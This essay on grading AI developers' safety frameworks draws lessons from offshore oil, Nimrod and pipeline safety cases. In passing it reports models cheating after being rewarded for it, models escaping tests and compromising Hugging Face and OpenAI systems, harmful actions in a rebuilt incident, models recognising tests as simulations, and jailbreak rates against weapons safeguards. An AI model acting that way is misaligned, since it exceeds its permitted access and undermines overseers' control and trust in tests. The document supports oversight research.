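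This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can cause more dangerous behaviour, so frequent cheating may be a useful precursor. It doesn't show that a model with an 8% cheating rate is more likely to cause a disaster than one with a 4% rate. OpenAI's newest model cheated least, yet the company had two of the year's most alarming escapes. Gray Swan tests models after their release, whereas the model that escaped in September was an internal research model, so a company could do well on the tracker and still have poor control inside its own laboratories.

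Gray Swan also measures how well safeguards stop people from getting help with weapons, which is closer to what the frameworks promise. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts on Astra and about 11 on Neon. OpenAI's safeguards were therefore more effective on this test, but the figures don't show whether either company's safeguards are adequate.

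### A correct conclusion from a weak procedure

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

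Anthropic bases its argument on three claims: its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent some of the remaining harm. If the first claim is true, the conclusion can be correct even if the evidence for the other two is poor.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 0.1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail:

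20% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.01%

Now suppose a new model is more capable, so the middle figure rises to 10%:

20% × 10% × 50% = 1%

The risk is 100 times as high, although the company's training, safeguards and governance haven't changed. The first result was low because of what the model couldn't do, so it gave no assurance about the next model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly with scale.

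The invented chicken plant could be in the same position. If a flock without Salmonella arrived one week, the plant would ship clean chicken even if its acid bath was too weak to kill the bacteria. An inspector who called that week's chicken safe would be right, but would find out that the bath was too weak only when a contaminated flock came in.

An adequate procedure for assessing risk must produce a different result when the risk is high. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would do this, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review therefore supports the claim that the remaining risk was acceptably low in the summer of 2026, if one accepts Anthropic's idea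 of "low", but not that Anthropic's procedure would keep it low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had raised a similar problem earlier in the year. It said the report's February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR's judgement has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from helping other AI developers. As a result, readers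 can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions about risk.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These concerns are reasonable, especially given the experience with pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the criticisms in METR's reviews went against Anthropic's interests, so they are more credible than praise from METR would be.

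### Why the record is hard to read

Outsiders see only the failures that someone finds and publishes. The next table compares two hypothetical developers.

| | Open developer | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky test runs | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures per 100,000 runs | 5 | 20 |
| Actual failures | 10 | 10 |
| Share of failures it finds | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 50% |
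| Published failures | 8 | 1 |

The secretive developer's tests fail four times as often as the open developer's, but the public hears about eight times as many failures at the open developer. Ranking the two by published incidents would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Rubrics make this problem worse because they reward disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern information sharing, and SaferAI's scoring also gives marks for transparency. Openness can therefore raise both a company's grade and its number of known failures. A researcher who found more incidents at highly graded companies might conclude that good frameworks do harm, when both figures reflected a willingness to publish.

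This bias also affects outside investigators to some extent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by AI agents, includes 18 cases from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it, so a developer that shares no models can't appear in that part of the catalogue.

More capable models can also fail in more ways. A model can escape through an unknown software flaw only if it can find one, and can pursue an attack for a day only if it can work for that long. The Claude runs that led to the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A developer with weaker models could therefore have worse safeguards but a cleaner record. The companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models, so simply comparing grades with safety records can't separate the quality of a framework from the difficulty of controlling the models it covers.

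Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, but its models change too. Anthropic rebuilt part of its Mythos 5 incident as a test and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement to changes in training. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first stated, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

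Asking several companies the same questions over the same period would reduce the differences in disclosure. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot study, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Participation was voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could stay out.

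## What would a rubric need before it could speak about risk?

Asking several AI developers the same questions makes their answers easier to compare, but most graders' questions are still about procedures. Industries where disasters are rare have tried to address risk more directly. They require firms to argue that their systems are safe, collect reports of near misses, and combine required plans with fixed measures, tests and liability.

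### Safety cases

In a safety case, a firm has to argue that its system is safe enough, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the method for AI when only four developers had published a safety framework. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on its website. A very short safety case might look like this:

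- Claim: the release adds no more than a 0.01% chance a year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people.
- Argument: an amateur would need help with laboratory work to carry out such an attack, and the model doesn't give amateurs useful help with it.
- Evidence: in a trial with harmless laboratory tasks, amateurs who used the model did no better than amateurs who used only a search engine.
- Scope: the case covers public use through the website, and lapses if the developer gives the model new tools or more training.

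A reviewer can challenge each step. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It also left out trained biologists, and the argument fails if the model helps them. The argument doesn't support the 0.01% figure either, so the developer would have to support that separately.

Test results without an argument don't make a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an AI example in which no argument connected the evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers of such a case can't see why the evidence is relevant or whether it is enough.

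A developer has to rely heavily on the argument because the acceptable risk may be tiny. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to show from its record alone that it met that limit.

Buhl and colleagues explain that to make a safety case, a developer must justify its framework as well as show that it followed it. For example, the developer might explain why a model below the capability thresholds is safe to release. Most procedural criteria leave out this question of whether the framework is adequate.

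### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended replacing Britain's detailed offshore rules with a system closer to Norway's, in which the government sets goals and companies work out how to meet them. Operators now need a safety case for each installation, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, must accept it before the operator starts work.

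According to the National Academies, this requires the operator to identify everything that could cause a major accident, explain how it will control each danger, and consult its workers. Most cases run to several hundred pages. HSE's specialists question the analysis and ask for better justifications. An operator that later breaks the promises in its case breaks the law. The operator must review the case thoroughly every five years, or sooner if something important changes.

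British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This gives reviewers a flexible standard for adequacy, but the operator makes the first judgement about what is practicable. A speaker from a North Sea coastal community told the National Academies' committee that operators might have too much power over these decisions.

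Officials, companies and union representatives told the committee that the new system had made major accidents less likely, but acknowledged they couldn't easily measure the effect. They know the industry well, but they helped build the system they were praising. Buhl and colleagues likewise found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

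### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (extract in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). It ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

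The main cause was that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a "tick-box exercise", a phrase quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found that many other military safety cases had problems too, including that they were too long, used obscure language and paid too little attention to major hazards. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* that December.

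If the people writing a safety case are already sure of the conclusion, they have little reason to look for evidence against it. A grader could guard against this by asking an AI developer to state, before testing, which results would stop a release. The grader should also ask what outside reviewers challenged and what changed as a result, since having an independent adviser didn't prevent the Nimrod failure.

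### Safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues think that research on AI safety cases concentrates too much on the decision to release a model. A developer tests the finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe. Aircraft makers base their safety argument on engineering decisions throughout the design as well as on test results. For AI, the equivalent would include choices about training data, safeguards during training, and monitoring after release.

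OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, partly addresses this criticism. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, staff practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

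In November OpenAI said that it isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for public release. A safety case would argue that these safeguards are enough, which would give a reviewer an argument to check. But a rubric that only checked whether OpenAI had a safety case would be grading the existence of another document, and the Nimrod aircraft would have passed because it had a safety case too.

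### Near misses

Major accidents are too rare to provide much data, so many industries also study precursors. These include near accidents, such as two aircraft almost colliding. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines near accidents as events that did no damage but could have under slightly different circumstances. Firms can learn from them without suffering the damage of a disaster.

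Norway's offshore regulator combines incidents such as gas leaks, fires and problems controlling wells into an index of major accident risk, giving more weight to more dangerous incidents. Using this index, it estimated that the risk fell by about half over roughly the decade before the National Academies' 2018 report.

The weights matter a lot in an index like this. Suppose a small leak has a 0.01% chance of becoming a disaster, but experts disagree about whether a serious well problem has a 1% or 0.2% chance.

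| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leaks | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Serious well problems | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| All incidents | 102 | 53 | −48% |
| Index, if the chance for a well problem is 1% | 0.030 | 0.035 | +17% |
| Index, if the chance for a well problem is 0.2% | 0.014 | 0.011 | −21% |

The same incidents could therefore mean either that the danger rose or that it fell. A regulator could still use both results to decide what to investigate, but would struggle to justify a fine with them.

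The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about precursors in general. They thought the data could help regulators monitor the effects of their rules and firms assess their own programmes. But they warned that precursors may be too weakly correlated with major accidents to serve as an enforceable standard. Regulators may also choose the precursors that are easiest to count, and firms that collect their own data may manipulate it.

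A limit on near misses would also punish firms for reporting them. The American offshore regulator instead has a separate statistics agency run a voluntary, confidential reporting system. Its findings are meant to help both the regulator and the industry. Participants in a discussion hosted by ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, suggested that encouraging firms to improve may matter more than taking regulatory action against them.

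### Which AI incidents could be warnings?

An AI incident is most likely to be a useful precursor if a safeguard failed that would also have to fail in a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident, which was itself a small accident, fits this description. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

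| Incident | What failed | Value as a precursor |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches real systems during a test | Containment | Probably high, especially if the model had to defeat several controls |
| A halt order doesn't stop a model | Shutdown | Probably high, because developers may have no later safeguard |
| Staff dismiss a correct warning about a model | Detection and response | Probably high, if the warning concerned serious behaviour |
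| A user gets past a filter and obtains help with a weapon | Protection against misuse | High only if the answer would really help |
| A model cheats on an office task | Training, and perhaps supervision | Uncertain |
| A model gives an offensive answer | Control of everyday behaviour | Probably low |

These ratings are judgements about how a catastrophe might happen, since nobody has enough data to test them.

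A rubric that simply subtracts marks for each incident would penalize developers that look harder, because they will find more. It could instead give marks for searching records, reporting how many runs were searched, explaining which safeguards failed, and repeating the test after fixing them. It could also score how many safeguards were left, since a model that defeats one of five independent barriers is less worrying than one that stops on its own when no barrier is left to stop it.

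A near-miss system could also collect the cases of lost control that California's law leaves out because nobody got hurt.

### Plans, parts and penalties for pipelines

American pipeline rules combine several ways of controlling risk. In 2000, the federal regulator began requiring risk management plans for large oil pipelines in addition to its technical rules, and it later extended the requirement to gas pipelines. It added the plans because many accidents came from combinations of equipment failures, old damage, design errors and human mistakes, which separate technical rules could easily miss.

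| Type of rule | Pipeline example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Required plan | Analyse the risks of a pipeline and choose how to control them | Write and follow a safety framework |
| Specific measure | Put a shut-off valve outside each building that gets gas | Run cybersecurity tests without a live internet connection |
| Test | Show that a pipe can withstand a set pressure | Show that a halt order stops a model within a set time |
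| Liability | Pay for the damage from an oil spill | Pay for the damage when a model breaks into another organisation's systems |

The valve and the pressure test protect people even if the operator's risk analysis is poor. The plan can cover dangers that the fixed rules missed. Liability gives the operator a reason to care about both, although it works less well if a company expects to go bankrupt or its managers expect to leave before anything goes wrong.

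The plans were the hardest part to enforce. In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and damaging more than 100 homes. Investigators found weaknesses in the operator's risk management programme, and similar ones after two other serious accidents. Federal officials told the National Academies that many operators still used simplistic methods to assess risk. For local gas systems, state inspectors got an 11-page checklist mainly for verifying documents, while the manual for inspecting large interstate pipelines had 132 pages.

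A government evaluation in 2016 found no clear evidence that the planning rules had brought the expected safety gains, particularly for gas transmission pipelines. It gave more credit to other rules, especially those meant to prevent digging damage to pipes. The evaluation came with many caveats, and the National Academies didn't check its statistics. But it is a good reason to grade specific protections separately, so that a high score for planning can't offset the lack of a protection such as a valve.

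Parts of a mixed regime can also work against each other. Pipeline companies were reluctant to share safety data because they feared someone would use it against them in court, which made it harder to learn from precursors to accidents. An AI law that combined strict liability with near-miss reporting might have the same problem unless it protected some reports. It could do this and still let victims sue over the damage.

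### Rewriting one criterion

Many rubrics contain a criterion like "the company monitors whether commitments are followed". A grader who sees only the framework can give full marks for a promise to monitor. A better criterion would name a commitment and define what counts as breaking it.

Suppose a developer commits to keeping models off the internet during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic wrongly believed it was doing in 2026. The table turns the original criterion into four, one for each claim. The thresholds are illustrative.

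| Claim | Rewritten criterion | Evidence | Access needed | Who judges | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The framework says who checks the connection, when they check it, and who must hear about a breach | The framework | Public documents | Any careful reader | One of these details is missing |
| Followed | Staff check every test and report every breach they find within a day | Logs, breach reports and interviews | A complete list of tests, plus confidential records | An auditor whom the developer doesn't choose or pay directly | Staff skipped a check in a random sample of 60 tests, or knew of a breach and didn't report it |
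| Effective | Monitoring detects an open connection and stops the test within one minute | 60 surprise drills in which assessors open a connection to a dummy system | Permission to run drills inside the developer's systems | Independent engineers who understand containment | Monitoring misses a drill or stops it too late |
| Adequate | The yearly risk of severe harm from breaches that monitoring misses is no more than 0.01% | A safety case that uses the records, drills and tests of the model's abilities | All of the above, plus access to the model and its test results | A public body sets the limit, and independent experts judge the case | The estimate is above the limit, or the experts reject an assumption it depends on |

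The sample of 60 comes from the 3/n rule. If staff skipped the check in 5% of tests, a random sample of 60 would include at least one skipped check about 95% of the time. But a pass doesn't prove that staff never skip the check. Five percent of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched would be about 7,000 runs.

The auditor must choose the sample from a complete list of tests. Otherwise the developer could leave out tests run by outside partners, where Anthropic's own monitoring had a gap.

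The drills show whether monitoring works, as long as staff and models can't recognise them. Assessors would need to vary how they open the connection, because a monitor may catch a familiar configuration error but miss a new route that a model finds. The dummy system keeps the drills from harming anyone outside.

A developer could pass the first three criteria and still fail on adequacy. Suppose it runs 100,000 tests a year, models get out in one of every 10,000, monitoring misses 5% of those breaches, and one in 1,000 missed breaches causes severe harm:

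100,000 × 0.01% × 5% × 0.1% = 0.05% a year

That is five times the limit. The developer could meet the limit by missing only 1% of breaches, but supporting that figure would take about 300 drills without a miss. The developer could also run fewer risky tests or prevent more breaches. The calculation assumes that breaches caught by monitoring do no severe harm, which the safety case would have to justify too.

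The one-in-1,000 figure is the hardest to support, and it could be much higher for a more capable model. If it rose to one in 100, the risk would be 0.5% a year even if the developer's monitoring hadn't changed. The safety case should therefore list the new abilities that would require the developer to replace it.

### The costs of a better rubric

Graders can publish their reasons for a score on a public document, but much of the evidence for the other three criteria would be confidential. The National Academies' committee couldn't read the safety cases that HSE had approved, because HSE doesn't release them. An AI developer would have a better reason than most to keep some details secret, since a full account of its safeguards could help attackers. Graders could still publish the claim, the limit, the result and their main objections, and say what kinds of evidence they had to leave out.

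OpenAI has started to give outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces external evaluations of the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site in a secure environment, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This access could support the *followed* and *effective* versions of the criterion. Readers would still need to know who chose the questions and whether OpenAI could block unwelcome findings.

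Expertise is scarce too. HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for roughly 320 installations. It reviewed around 100 safety cases a year and charged operators for the time. American regulators struggled to hire engineers because the industry paid more, and AI companies would probably outbid a government by even more. There are far fewer AI developers than oil platforms, but their products change much faster. Google released two Gemini models within six days in November, while an oil platform can go five years between full reviews. Assessors could save time by reusing the parts of a safety case that cover shared systems, such as containment, and focusing on what is new in each model.

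Detailed criteria could also lock in immature practices. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case should fit a particular system and change with it. A rubric based on OpenAI's safety rules, which the company was already rewriting in August 2026, would have rewarded developers for following outdated rules.

Vague criteria also have drawbacks. The American pipeline regulator has been adding detail to its planning rules because operators didn't know what a good plan looked like. British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept their planning rules more general because they worry that companies will take less responsibility if the government tells them exactly what to do.

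British guidance on lifeboats suggests a compromise. The law requires a safe way to leave a platform. The guidance recommends enough lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, but operators can use a different standard if they can justify it. An AI rubric could likewise set the claim that a developer must support and put the details, such as 60 drills and a one-minute limit, in guidance that graders update every year. A developer could use a better method if it showed that the resulting evidence was at least as strong.
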